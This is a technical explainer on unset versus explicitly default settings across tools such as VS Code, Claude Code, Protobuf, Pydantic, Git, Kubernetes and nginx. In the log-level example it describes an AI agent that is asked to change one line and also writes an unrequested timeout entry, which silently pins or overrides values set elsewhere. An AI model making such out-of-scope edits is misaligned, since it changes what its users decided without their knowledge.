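# Unset versus explicitly default settings, and how AI agents confuse them

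## How a setting gets its value, and what "unset" means

A setting is a named value that controls how a program behaves, such as the size of the text in an editor or the number of seconds a program waits for a reply before giving up. A setting is *unset* when nobody has specified a value for it. It has an *explicit default* when a person or a program has specified the same value the system would have used anyway. The two usually produce the same behaviour when the configuration is first written, so people often treat them as the same thing. The difference matters when the default changes, when another part of the configuration supplies a value, or when someone later asks what the owner of the system decided. Legal theorists draw a similar distinction between an act that no rule forbids and an act that a rule expressly permits.

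Programmers have dealt with the difference between unset and explicitly default settings for decades. More recently, language models have begun editing configuration files for people, and a model asked to change one setting can also write out values for others. Knowing where a setting gets its value helps explain what those extra entries do.

### Files and defaults

Visual Studio Code, a code editor, is a typical example. Microsoft's *User and workspace settings* explains that the editor stores a user's choices in a text file called settings.json. Each entry pairs a name with a value, such as `"files.autoSaveDelay": 1000`. Other programs use YAML, a format with less punctuation, where an entry looks like `timeout: 30`.

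Such a file rarely covers every setting. The program's developers give a setting a *default*, which the program uses when nobody has specified a value. The file may not even exist. Anthropic says that installing Claude Code, its AI programming tool, doesn't create a settings file. Deleting an entry restores the default, so Microsoft tells users to reset the whole editor by deleting the entries in settings.json rather than typing in every default value.

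So the contents of the file are distinct from the *effective value*, which is the value the program actually uses. Helm, a tool that installs applications on clusters of servers, prints both. In an example in Helm's *Values Files*, an application package has the default `favoriteDrink: coffee`. When a user installs it without specifying any values, Helm's output shows an empty set of user-supplied values and a computed value of `coffee`.

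### Layers and precedence

Many programs look for settings in more than one place. Each place is a *layer*, and a *precedence* rule determines which layer wins when several specify the same setting. Anthropic lists five layers for Claude Code, from the highest precedence to the lowest:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its members' machines
2. settings that someone passes on the command line for a single session
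3. one person's settings for one project
4. the settings that a team shares for a project
5. one person's settings for all projects

For each setting, the program "uses the value from the highest level that sets it". Suppose a user turns off the tips under Claude Code's progress indicator in the file for all projects. If the team's shared file for one project turns them on, the user sees tips only in that project. The user can turn them off again there, without affecting colleagues, in their personal file for that project.

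When a layer has no entry for a setting, the program skips that layer and looks further down instead of treating the missing entry as a choice of the default.

Each program's designers choose which layer takes precedence. Visual Studio Code and Claude Code both put the organisation's policy at the top. According to Docker's *User Settings*, Docker Agent, a program for running AI agents, places a user's own safety setting above any that an agent's author has put in the agent's file. If no source specifies a safety mode, Docker Agent applies a built-in rule that lets the agent use read-only tools freely but requires it to ask before using any other.

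### The rule as a formula

Number the layers from 1 (highest precedence) to n (lowest). For a given setting, let vᵢ be the content of layer i. It is either a value or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "unset" and is distinct from every value. Let d be the built-in default. The effective value E is then:

- E = vₖ, where k is the smallest i for which vᵢ ≠ ⊥
- E = d, if vᵢ = ⊥ for every i

A more compact version uses an operator ▷, "or else". Define a ▷ b as a when a is a value, and as b when a is ⊥. Then

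E = v₁ ▷ v₂ ▷ … ▷ vₙ ▷ d

It follows that ⊥ ▷ b = b for every b, so an unset layer lets through whatever lies beneath it. It also follows that a ▷ b = a for every value a, even when a equals d. The formula doesn't compare a layer's value with the default, so a layer that contains the default blocks the layers beneath it just as a layer with any other value does.

The formula works only if the program can distinguish ⊥ from an ordinary value, and some programs cannot. Docker Agent has a command-line switch for hiding tool results. The switch defaults to "false", and the program does not track whether the user typed it. Docker warns that if a user has saved "true" and passes "false" for one run, the saved "true" still applies. The program would need a separate record of whether anyone set the field, which Google's *Application Note* calls field presence.

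*CSS Cascading and Inheritance Level 3* (Etemad and Atkins, 2021), a standard for the language that controls the appearance of web pages, formally defines the same two steps. The first selects a "cascaded value" from the values that style sheets declare for a property. An element has at most one cascaded value for each property, and may have none. The second step, "defaulting", ensures that the element has exactly one "specified value" for the property. The standard's table of examples includes one element with no declared width and another with the declaration `width: auto`, where `auto` is also the initial value. Both have the specified value `auto`, but only the second has a cascaded value.

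Some programs make exceptions to the rule. Claude Code combines most lists from different layers instead of choosing one, and Visual Studio Code merges settings that are themselves groups of named values. Anthropic describes a variable, ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL, that takes effect only when no settings file specifies a model, so a model entry in any file disables it, whichever model the entry names.

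### Five states of a stored setting

For example, a program might have a built-in timeout of 30 seconds and a YAML project file. The file can be in one of five states with respect to the timeout.

| State | Entry in the project file | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unset | none | The program looks in the next layer down |
| Explicit null | `timeout: null` | Depends on the program |
| Empty value | `timeout: ""` | A value with nothing in it; a program that needs a number may reject it |
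| Explicit default | `timeout: 30` | 30 seconds |
| Explicit non-default | `timeout: 45` | 45 seconds |

An explicit null is a written marker for "no value", and programs handle it differently. Terraform, a tool for describing servers and networks in files, treats null as if the entry were missing, according to HashiCorp's *Types and Values*, so Terraform's null is equivalent to ⊥ in the formula. In Helm, null deletes the key from the package's own defaults. In Helm's example, a package checks an application's health with a web request by default. A user who adds a different kind of check ends up with both, and the cluster rejects the combination. Setting the web check to null removes it. This null removes d, whereas an unset entry would leave d in effect. IETF's *RFC 7396*, a standard for sending changes to a JSON document, also treats null as an instruction to remove an existing value.

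Empty values can also be confused with unset ones. In Bash, a common command-line shell, a variable can exist but contain no characters. The expression `${v-word}` substitutes "word" only if the variable v is unset, while `${v:-word}` substitutes it if v is unset or empty. (GNU's *3.5.3 Shell Parameter Expansion* calls the empty string "null", a term that doesn't mean the same thing in every system.) For lists, the effect of an empty value depends on the merging rule. An empty list in a Visual Studio Code project file replaces the user's own list, leaving no entries. An empty list of permissions in a Claude Code project file adds nothing to the combined list, so it has the same effect as an unset one.

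Whether an explicit entry is a default or a non-default depends on the program's current built-in value. The entry `timeout: 30` is an explicit default only while the built-in value is 30. If the developers release a version with a default of 10, the same unedited entry becomes an explicit non-default. A setting with no entry stays unset when the default changes.

### An agent changes the log level

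An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools. Claude Code works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model reads files, changes them, runs commands and checks the results. Anthropic describes two main tools for changing files. The Edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. The Write tool creates a file or overwrites an existing one with complete new contents, so the model has to produce every line again, including those it wasn't asked to change.

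Either tool can add an entry, though a full rewrite gives a model more room to alter things. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, asked two models to make 83 single-field edits to configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. When the models rewrote the whole file, the smaller one changed something unrelated in 97.6% of runs and the stronger one in 2.4%. Those figures include all unrelated changes, so they don't show how often an unset setting became explicit.

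Now suppose that the project file in the timeout example contains a single line:

```
log_level: info
```

The log level controls how much detail a program records about its own activity. A developer asks an agent to change it to `debug`. The agent does so, and also writes out the timeout:

```
log_level: debug
timeout: 30
```

The number is correct in that 30 is the built-in default. The example assumes that the program also reads an organisation layer, which supplies starting values that the project layer can override. The effect of the extra line depends on everything outside the file.

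| Situation | Timeout if the file has no timeout line | Timeout with `timeout: 30` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 30 | 30 |
| The built-in default later becomes 10 | 10 | 30 |
| The organisation layer contains 60 | 60 | 30 |

If nothing else changes, the program behaves the same with or without the line, so the agent can check its work by running every test in the project and all of them will pass. The extra entry is still visible to anyone who inspects the configuration. Visual Studio Code's filter for modified settings, for example, also lists any setting with an entry in the file, even if the value equals the default. Microsoft recommends the filter to people who may have configured something by accident.

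If the developers later cut the default to 10 seconds, perhaps because long waits were tying up connections, every project without a timeout line moves to 10 and this one stays at 30. Setting a value explicitly so that later changes to the default don't affect it is called *pinning*. Here the agent has pinned the timeout although nobody wanted that, and the effect may appear months later, when nobody connects it with a change to the log level.

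The edit does damage soonest when the organisation layer already sets a value. If that value is 60, the effective timeout drops from 60 to 30 as soon as the agent saves the file. The agent wrote the correct default, but the default was not the value in force. If the agent had looked up the effective value and written `timeout: 60`, the timeout would not have dropped, but the project would have stayed at 60 after the organisation moved to 90.

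Where the harm occurs depends on the order of precedence. Under Claude Code's order, a managed value of 60 would override the project's line, so nothing would drop. But the shared project file overrides the personal settings that each person applies to all projects, so a colleague who had chosen 60 in their personal settings would drop to 30 in this project.

An unrequested change of this kind, from unset to explicit or the reverse, is a *presence flip*. For example, an agent tidying a file might delete `timeout: 30` as redundant when someone had pinned that value on purpose.

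### Equal now and equal under later changes

The example yields an exact definition. Let p and q be two versions of the project file, and let e stand for everything outside it that affects the result, meaning the other layers and the built-in defaults. Write E(p, e) for the full set of effective values. With e₀ as the surroundings today:

- p and q are *equal now* if E(p, e₀) = E(q, e₀).
- p and q are *equal under later changes* if E(p, e) = E(q, e) for every e that could come about.

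Files that are equal under all later changes are also equal now, because the current surroundings are one of the possible cases. The converse is false. With no organisation value and a default of 30, the two files in the timeout example give the same timeout now, but they would give different ones if the default changed to 10. Programming language theory has long used the stricter notion, in which two fragments of code are observationally equivalent only if either can replace the other in any surrounding program without changing the result.

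By the formula, a file that leaves the timeout unset and a file that contains `timeout: c` give different effective values exactly when no higher layer specifies a timeout and the lower layers, together with the default, yield something other than c. A higher layer can therefore hide the difference. If a developer always starts the program with a timeout of 20 on the command line, both files give 20, and any difference appears only when the developer omits that option.

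A test that runs the program only in its current environment can't distinguish a file that leaves a setting unset from one that explicitly sets it to the default. A test can distinguish them if it changes the default or adds a value in a lower layer. A text diff of the edit also works because it shows the added line.

How much this matters depends on which changes could actually happen. The two files will always behave the same if the developers have promised never to change the default, no other layer exists, and nobody will add one. Such promises are uncommon, and sometimes a program's maker says that a default may change. Claude Code, for example, can cap the memory available to the processes it starts, and one variable lists the kinds of process to exempt. While that variable is unset, configuration on Anthropic's servers determines which additional process types are capped, and this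 can change over time. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a fixed set to set the variable.

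## How data formats and interfaces record a missing value

A text file can represent ⊥, the "unset" symbol in the formula for the effective value, by leaving a line out. Data in a program's memory often can't be left out this way. A 32-bit integer has 2³² possible bit patterns, and each of them is a number. To also record that nobody has specified a value, a program needs one more state, so it must either store something extra alongside the number or reserve one of the numbers to mean "unset". A yes-or-no setting stored in one bit has the same problem, since it needs three states and the bit has only two.

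Reserving a value to mean "missing" works until somebody needs to record that value as real data. In one of the most widely used data formats, the reserved value can be zero.

### Implicit and explicit presence

Protocol Buffers, or Protobuf, is a format that Google developed for exchanging data between programs. A developer declares the fields of a message in a schema, and a compiler generates code for handling the messages in C++, Java, Python and other languages. An encoded message is a series of pairs, each identifying a field and giving its value, so the encoding can represent a missing value by omitting the field's pair. The distinction between an unset field and one explicitly set to its default is lost in the generated code, which converts the message to an object in memory and back.

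Google's guide to field presence describes two ways for the generated code to work. Under *implicit presence*, the object stores only the field's value. An unset number is 0, and an unset string is empty. When the program encodes the object, it leaves out every such field that contains its default. Under *explicit presence*, the object also stores whether the field has been set. The generated code then has methods such as `has_foo`, which checks whether the field `foo` is set, and `clear_foo`, which unsets it. When the program encodes this object, it includes every field that has been set, even if the value is the default.

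Under implicit presence, a 0 can mean that someone chose 0, that someone wrote 0 to clear the field, or that nobody ever set it. The object is the same in all three cases.

### Merging a patch that contains zero

Suppose a server stores a message in which `retries`, the number of times a program tries again after a failure, is 5. A client can change it by sending a *patch*, a partial message that the server merges into the stored one. The client wants no retries at all, so its patch sets the field to 0. Under implicit presence, the following happens:

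1. The client writes 0 into the patch. The field already contained 0, so the patch doesn't change.
2. The client's code encodes the patch and leaves out `retries`, because it contains the default.
3. The server decodes the patch and again has an object in which `retries` is 0.
4. The merging code skips fields that contain their defaults, and the stored value stays at 5.

Under explicit presence, the client's object records that someone set `retries`. The encoded patch includes the 0, the server copies it, and the stored value becomes 0.

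In the notation of the previous section, merging a patch p into a stored value t under explicit presence gives p ▷ t, where p may be ⊥. Under implicit presence, the result is t if p = 0 and p otherwise, so 0 is treated as ⊥. A different merging rule wouldn't help, because `retries` is 0 both in a patch that sets it to 0 and in a patch that changes only another field. If the server copied zeros, every patch that changed only another field would also turn off retries.

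A separate *field mask* can supply the missing information. Google's *Field masks*, a guideline for designers of programming interfaces, defines the mask as a list of the fields to update. The client sends the list with the new data, and the server ignores any field that isn't on the list, even if the message contains a new value for it.

| Client's intention | Implicit presence | Explicit presence | Implicit presence with a mask |
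|---|---|---|---|
| Change `retries` to 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 (mask lists `retries`) |
| Change `retries` to 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 (mask lists `retries`) |
| Leave `retries` alone | 5 | 5 | 5 (mask omits `retries`) |

The guideline also requires that reading some fields with a mask and sending the result back with the same mask changes nothing. But a mask covers only one request, so if the stored field has implicit presence, the server ends up with a 0 and no record of whether anyone chose it.

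A program that passes a message along can also lose presence. In an example from Google's guide, client A has a schema with explicit presence for `foo`, and client B has the same schema with implicit presence. A sends a message to B, which decodes it, encodes it again and returns it. If A sets `foo` to 1, it comes back set to 1. If A sets `foo` to 0, it still reads as 0 when it comes back, but `has_foo` returns false, so the field has gone from explicitly set to unset without anyone editing it. This happens only when the value is the default, so a developer who tests the exchange with a 1 won't see it.

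### How Google removed presence tracking and brought it back

Proto2, the first version of the Protobuf language that Google released publicly, records whether each single-valued field has been set. *Protobuf Buffers v3.0.0-alpha-1* (Xiao, 2014) announced a successor, proto3, that stopped recording this for numbers, text and other basic types. The change made Protobuf easier to implement in languages such as Go and Objective-C, where a message can be a plain structure with one slot per field.

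Some users objected. Sumit Kumar replied that financial software depends on the difference. A limit order, an order to trade at a stated price or better, is valid with a price of 0 and invalid with no price. Xiao told another user that most people were thought not to use presence much, and that those who did could add a true-or-false field to record it. This amounts to building explicit presence by hand. Another user, Alfred Kwan, pointed out that developers would have to name and maintain an extra field for every optional one.

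Google later let proto3 developers label a field `optional` to restore tracking of whether it had been set. The label was experimental in compiler version 3.12 and has worked without a special flag since version 3.15. Google's guide now recommends it for all basic types in proto3 unless a developer has a specific reason to leave it out.

Protobuf has since replaced proto2 and proto3 with *editions*, which are numbered by year and each have a set of default behaviours. In *Edition Zero Features*, the design document for the first edition, the developers mcy, zhangskz and mkruskal-google (2022) chose explicit presence as the default. They expected few people to notice, because proto3's design "discourages thinking about presence", though they conceded that this was hard to prove. Protobuf's *Feature Settings for Editions* lists explicit presence as the default for both the 2023 and 2024 editions.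 Lists are still an exception, because no version distinguishes an empty list from an absent one.

The presence rule is itself a setting with a default, and that default changes when a proto3 file moves to an edition. The Protobuf team plans to release a migration tool, Prototiller, that preserves the old behaviour by setting it explicitly, for example as `features.field_presence = IMPLICIT`. Unlike the agent in the timeout example, Prototiller is designed to pin the setting, and developers can delete the entry when they want the new behaviour.

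### The case for not tracking presence

Google has published two different pieces of advice on when to use `optional`. *Unset field values*, a design guideline also known as AIP-149, says there is usually "no meaningful difference" between setting a field to its default and not setting it. It tells designers to use `optional` if and only if a service needs to distinguish the two. Its example is a book's rating from 0 to 5, where a rating of 0 is different from no rating. The guideline advises designers to generally prefer an alternative that avoids the distinction and, in practice, to use `optional` only for integers and floating-point numbers.

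For ordinary data, it is reasonable not to track whether a field was set. Each tracked field adds a case for every client to handle, and few services need to distinguish a book with an empty title from a book with no title. Proto3 also fixes the default for each type, so a later release can't change a default from 0 to 10 within the format. If a field takes one of a fixed list of named choices, designers can reserve the zero entry for "unknown" instead of tracking presence. According to Google's presence guide, this is effectively the same as explicit presence when zero isn't otherwise a valid choice.

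Settings are a harder case because a designer may not know at the start whether a field will need presence tracking. If 0 means "don't wait" and an absent timeout means "use the organisation's value", the service needs the distinction and should track presence under AIP-149's test. But a service with one layer may get a second one years later. Changing the field is difficult by then, because Google classes adding or removing `optional` as a breaking change. In Go, for instance, the field's type changes, and clients and servers have to update their code together. This is a good reason to track presence from the beginning for settings that might one day have another layer, although the presence guide justifies its broader advice only by the smoother path to editions.

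### Absence and null in JSON Merge Patch

JSON needs no extra record, because an object lists its members by name and can leave any of them out. It also has a written null. A patch can therefore treat a member in three ways, and Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, the standard with the number RFC 7396, gave each of them a meaning. If the stored document is `{"log_level": "info", "timeout": 30}`, the results are as follows:

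| Patch | What happens to the timeout | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| `{"log_level": "debug"}` | Absent from the patch, so it stays | `{"log_level": "debug", "timeout": 30}` |
| `{"timeout": 45}` | The new value replaces the old one | `{"log_level": "info", "timeout": 45}` |
| `{"timeout": null}` | The server removes the entry | `{"log_level": "info"}` |

The same rule applies inside nested objects, so a client can remove an author's family name and leave the given name untouched. But to drop one item from a list, the client has to send the whole list without it.

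Because null means "remove", a merge patch cannot add a member whose value is null. Hoffman and Snell acknowledge this limit and recommend the format for documents that don't use explicit nulls. One of their test cases shows that a null already in the document stays there if the patch doesn't include that member. But a Helm user can switch off one of a package's defaults by setting it to null, and a merge patch cannot create that entry.

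The format also relies on clients to leave out any fields they don't want to change. A client that writes null for every field it has no value for will delete those fields from the stored document.

### Pydantic's record of set fields

That mistake is easy to make in Python, because Python's null, `None`, is a common default for optional fields. Roman Imankulov gives the example of a web service that lists tasks and accepts an optional due date as a filter. A due date of `None` could mean either that the user wants tasks with no due date or that the user doesn't want to filter by date.

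Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, records which fields the caller supplied in `model_fields_set`. Pydantic's *Serialization* describes two options for leaving fields out when a program writes an object out, using the example of a user with a name and an age that defaults to 18. The option `exclude_unset` leaves out fields that nobody supplied, while `exclude_defaults` leaves out fields whose value equals the default, including an age that the caller explicitly set to 18.

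| Data supplied | Output with no option | With `exclude_unset` | With `exclude_defaults` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | name, age 18 | name | name |
| Name, and age 18 | name, age 18 | name, age 18 | name |

Only `exclude_unset` preserves the difference between the two rows. With no option, the program writes out an age that nobody supplied, and with `exclude_defaults` it drops an age that the caller did supply. A third option, `exclude_none`, drops every `None`, including one that the caller supplied deliberately.

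Pydantic's record of which fields were set is only as reliable as the data it receives. If a tool's interface forces a language model to fill in every field, Pydantic will list every field as set. Later code can also change the record, since assigning a value to a field after creating the object marks that field as set. Pydantic is experimenting with an alternative, a special value called `MISSING` that is close to a literal ⊥ and that the library always omits from its output.

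### Unset and unspecified in Git

Git, the program that most software projects use to track versions of their files, has both concepts but gives them confusing names. A project can assign attributes to its files, and the `text` attribute controls whether Git converts the characters at the ends of lines, which differ between Windows and other systems. According to the Git manual, an attribute has four possible states:

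| Entry | Git's name for the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt text` | Set | Git converts line endings |
| `notes.txt -text` | Unset | Git does not convert them |
| `notes.txt text=auto` | Set to a value | Git checks whether the file is text before converting |
| No entry | Unspecified | The configuration variable `core.autocrlf` determines the result |

In Git, an "unset" attribute has an explicit value, false. Git uses "unspecified" for what other systems and this report call unset. Someone who writes `-text` to clear the attribute will instead turn off line-ending conversion, and `core.autocrlf` will have no effect.

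Git also lets a later line return an attribute to the unspecified state. The layer formula has no equivalent, because a higher layer can replace a value with another value but cannot bring back ⊥. A Git project might apply `* text=auto` to all files. Later lines override earlier ones, so the project can then add `notes.txt !text`, where the exclamation mark makes `text` unspecified again for that one file.

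### Two outages that began with a blank

In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the Australian pension fund UniSuper's private cloud, a dedicated set of virtual servers. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one input parameter blank. The system assigned a default that nobody knew about at the time, a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested.

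The deletion affected one of the fund's several private clouds. Backups in Google's storage service survived, and the two companies used them and other backup software to restore the cloud. UniSuper came back online on 15 May, according to TechSpot.

Better presence tracking might not have prevented the deletion. The system filled a blank with a default, as most programs do, but the default was destructive and the operators didn't know it existed. Google Cloud had retired the tool in late 2023, months before the deletion. It has since corrected the behaviour that marked such private clouds for deletion and checked all the others by hand.

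The February 2026 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, happened because a program did not distinguish an empty value from a missing one. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can find them. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the company had written an automated task to remove prefixes that customers no longer wanted. To get the list, the task sent the request `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, which names the parameter `pending_delete` but gives it no value.

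The server's code looked up the value of `pending_delete` and returned the prefixes awaiting deletion only if that value was not an empty string. The code was written in Go, where the lookup gives an empty string both when a parameter is missing and when it is present without a value. The server therefore handled the request as if it had no filter and returned every customer prefix. The task treated them all as due for deletion and began to remove them, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products.

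The task had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Cloudflare restored the last of them that evening, a little over five hours after the withdrawals began. Cloudflare's tests had covered the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own.

Google attributes the blank parameter to human operators, and Cloudflare attributes its outage to a bug in the cleanup task. Neither company mentions an AI agent in its account. Tuber and Trumic write that reading the flag as a string had made its value hard for both client and server to interpret. Cloudflare plans to standardise the interface so that its systems can check whether a request is properly formed, and to halt changes automatically when too many prefixes disappear or they disappear too quickly.

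## What changes when software finds a default written out

The Cloudflare outage happened because a server treated an empty value as a missing one. Software that handles the difference correctly can also surprise people, because an entry that only repeats the default may still change the result. It can keep the old value after the default changes, override a value set in another layer, or overwrite a number that another program manages. Some systems have rules that apply only to explicit values.

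### The value no longer follows the default

Claude Code has an *effort level*, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Higher levels generally give better answers but take longer and use more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to remind people they could change the level, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

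The reversal reached users in two stages. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists it on 7 April for Team and Enterprise plans and for people who connect through an API key or a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers got it in version 2.1.117, according to Anthropic's release notes from later in April. For about two weeks, two people with no effort entry in their settings could get different levels because they were on different plans.

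Anthropic's account doesn't mention users who had already chosen a level for themselves. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave some relevant information in early April, when he posted on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that a level set by the user is "sticky across sessions" and that the team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf. Later documentation, Anthropic's *Model configuration*, also places a saved level above the model's default. If the same order applied in March, the two changes had these effects on Opus 4.6 users with a Team plan:

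| Entry in the user's settings | February | 4 March to 6 April | From 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | high | medium | high |
| `"effortLevel": "high"`, saved in February | high | high | high |
| `"effortLevel": "medium"`, saved in March | (not yet saved) | medium | medium |

Both saved entries were explicit defaults when the users made them, so neither had any visible effect at first. When the default was later lowered, the February entry kept its owner at the previous level. The March entry kept its owner on medium after colleagues with no entry had returned to high. A user held on medium this way can run `/effort auto` to clear the saved level.

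Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop version or Cowork, its tool for general office tasks, could not change the default effort level. A user called richardjennings told Cherny that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output dropped, and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result. He now pins the effort at max.

A pinned value can also change meaning while its text stays the same. Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model. In its tests, the newer Opus 5.5 at medium did at least as well on coding and knowledge work as Opus 5 at high, so a user who had saved "high" for an older model would carry over more effort than the new one needs. Opus 5.5 and later models therefore ignore the old `effortLevel` entry in a user's personal settings file and start at their own default until the user saves a level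 for them specifically. But according to Anthropic's *settings reference*, the same entry in a project file or in an organisation's managed settings still applies to every model.

Pins can also stop working. In the version that introduced the medium default, Anthropic stopped offering Opus 4 and 4.1 through its own service and gave Opus 4.6 to users who had pinned either model.

Software can also turn a default into an explicit value without anyone editing a file. Claude Code sends its default effort level to Anthropic's API as an ordinary parameter. Even if the user has never set a level, the API receives an explicit one and doesn't apply its own default. Users who want the API's default can set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` to `auto` or `unset`, and Claude Code then sends no level.

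When a safety classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, Claude Code switches the session to the older Opus 4.8 but keeps the level of the flagged request. If that level was Opus 5.5's default of medium, Opus 4.8 also runs at medium, as if someone had chosen it, instead of at its own default of high.

### The entry overrides another layer

In Kubernetes, applications run in *pods*, groups of one or more containers that share a machine. Each pod has a *service account*, an identity its programs can use to make requests to Kubernetes. By default, Kubernetes places a credential for that account in a file inside the pod. Many applications never need the credential, and an attacker who breaks into the pod can read the file and use whatever permissions the account has.

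An administrator can turn this off for every pod that uses a service account by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the account. A pod's specification can contain the same setting, and the pod's value takes precedence if both are set, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. In the earlier notation, the effective value is pod ▷ account ▷ true.

| Service account | Pod | Does the pod get the credential? |
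|---|---|---|
| Unset | Unset | Yes |
| Unset | `true` | Yes |
| `false` | Unset | No |
| `false` | `true` | Yes |

The first two rows give the same result, so a developer who tests a pod with an ordinary service account will see no difference between omitting the setting and writing `true`. In the last two rows, writing `true` restores a credential that the administrator had removed. The application works either way because it never reads the extra file, so this mistake is harder to notice than the shortened timeout in the earlier example, which could cause requests to fail.

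Security tools can miss the pod's setting as well. According to a GitHub bug report, Kubescape, which scans Kubernetes configurations for weaknesses, appeared to check only the service account. It would raise a false alarm if the account allowed the credential but the pod refused it, and report no problem if the account refused the credential but the pod allowed it. The reporter thought the second error might be worse.

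In the web server nginx, writing out one setting can cancel others. Its configuration consists of nested blocks. A `server` block holds the settings for a site, and `location` blocks inside it hold settings for particular addresses. The `add_header` directive adds a line of information, called a header, to the server's responses. According to nginx's *Module ngx_http_headers_module*, a block inherits these directives from the block around it only if it has none of its own. A single `add_header` in an inner block therefore cancels all the inherited ones, including those for unrelated headers.

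Suppose a site's configuration is as follows:

```
server {
    add_header Strict-Transport-Security "max-age=31536000";
    add_header X-Frame-Options "DENY";

    location /help/ {
        add_header X-Frame-Options "DENY";
    }
}
```

The first header requires browsers to use only encrypted connections to the site for the next year. The second prevents other sites from displaying this site's pages inside their own. Without the line in the `location` block, pages under `/help/` would have both headers. The added line repeats a value already in force, but it immediately removes the encryption header from those pages.

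The repeated `add_header` line shows that the compact formula can miss an effect because it treats each setting separately. nginx inherits `add_header` lines as a group, so repeating one line replaces the whole group. The repeated line isn't strictly an explicit default, since `add_header` has no built-in default.

Klausen (2024), in *Fix missing HSTS header for some URLs due to nginx "directive inheritance"*, found that some addresses belonging to the Arch Linux operating system project lacked the HSTS header. He moved the header into a separate file and included it before all the other `add_header` lines, which made the inherited value explicit wherever inheritance would fail. When another user reported missing headers as a bug, the developer Maxim Dounin closed the report on nginx's tracker as invalid, because the documentation describes the behaviour and most nginx directives inherit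 similarly. The documentation now adds that administrators can redefine the inheritance rules.

A program occasionally deletes explicit entries so that they won't block values from another layer. An organisation's administrator can choose a default model for Claude Code that members remain free to override. When the administrator changes that default, Claude Code removes the `model` entry from each member's personal settings once, the next time the member starts an interactive session. This removes deliberate choices as well as leftover entries, so members who want their old model have to select it again.

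### Two programs write to the same field

Sometimes two programs write to the same place rather than to separate layers, and the later one replaces what the earlier one wrote.

In Kubernetes, a *Deployment* is an object that keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. Its `replicas` field sets that number, and the default is 1. Developers usually describe a Deployment in a file called a manifest, which they send to Kubernetes with `kubectl apply`. An *autoscaler* can then change the same `replicas` field as demand rises and falls.

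Suppose a shop's Deployment has 40 pods because the site is busy, and its autoscaler has a minimum of 1. Someone has written `replicas: 1` in the manifest, perhaps because it is the default. A developer then changes an unrelated line and applies the manifest again:

1. Kubernetes sets the desired number of pods to 1.
2. The other 39 pods begin to shut down.
3. The remaining pod receives all the traffic, with one fortieth of the previous capacity.
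4. The autoscaler measures the overload and starts adding pods.

The autoscaler cannot return to 40 pods in one step. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, by default it can add four pods or double the current number, whichever is more, every 15 seconds. The fastest recovery is therefore 1 → 5 → 10 → 20 → 40, with 45 seconds between the first increase and the fourth. New pods also need time to start.

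Recovery can be slower still, because the autoscaler calculates how many pods it wants from the load it measures:

desired number = ⌈current number × measured load ÷ target load⌉

If the 40 pods were running at exactly the target, 50% of each pod's processor allowance, they were doing enough work to keep 20 pods fully busy. If a pod cannot use more than 100% of its allowance, the single remaining pod registers only 100%, so the formula gives 2 pods, although 40 are needed. The next results are 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 40. If the autoscaler checks every 15 seconds, at least 75 seconds pass between the first and last of these six increases.

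The drop happens again every time someone applies the manifest while the autoscaler has more than one pod running, so a team that releases ten times a day could cause ten drops a day. Writing the current number into the file would help only briefly. If the manifest contained `replicas: 40` and the autoscaler had since gone up to 55, applying it would remove 15 pods.

Kubernetes therefore recommends removing `replicas` from the manifest when an autoscaler sets the replica count. But deleting the line can cause the same drop, because `kubectl apply` keeps a record of the last configuration it applied. If a field is in that record but missing from the new manifest, the command removes it, and Kubernetes then fills in the default of 1.

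| `replicas` in the last applied configuration | `replicas` in the new manifest | Result with 40 pods running |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Stays at 40 |
| Absent or 1 | 1 | Drops to 1 |
| 1 | Absent | Drops to 1 |

A manifest with no `replicas` line can have two effects, depending on whether an earlier version had one. To remove the line safely, a developer first uses `kubectl apply edit-last-applied` to delete `replicas` from Kubernetes' record of the last applied manifest, then deletes it from the manifest itself. The first step doesn't change the number of pods. A newer Kubernetes method, Server-Side Apply, records which program manages each field, and developers can use it to hand `replicas` over to the autoscaler.

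An unwanted 0 would do more lasting damage than an unwanted 1. If the desired number is 0 and the autoscaler's minimum is higher, the autoscaler stops adjusting the Deployment until someone changes either number by hand. Kubernetes provides this as a way to pause autoscaling during maintenance. But a careless conversion from a format without field presence might write 0 for every missing number, which would shut down the application and leave the autoscaler unable to restart it.

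### The rules distinguish the two states by design

In the Kubernetes and nginx examples, the effects of writing out a default follow from general rules about inheritance and updates. In other systems, the designers deliberately gave an absent setting and an explicit value different meanings.

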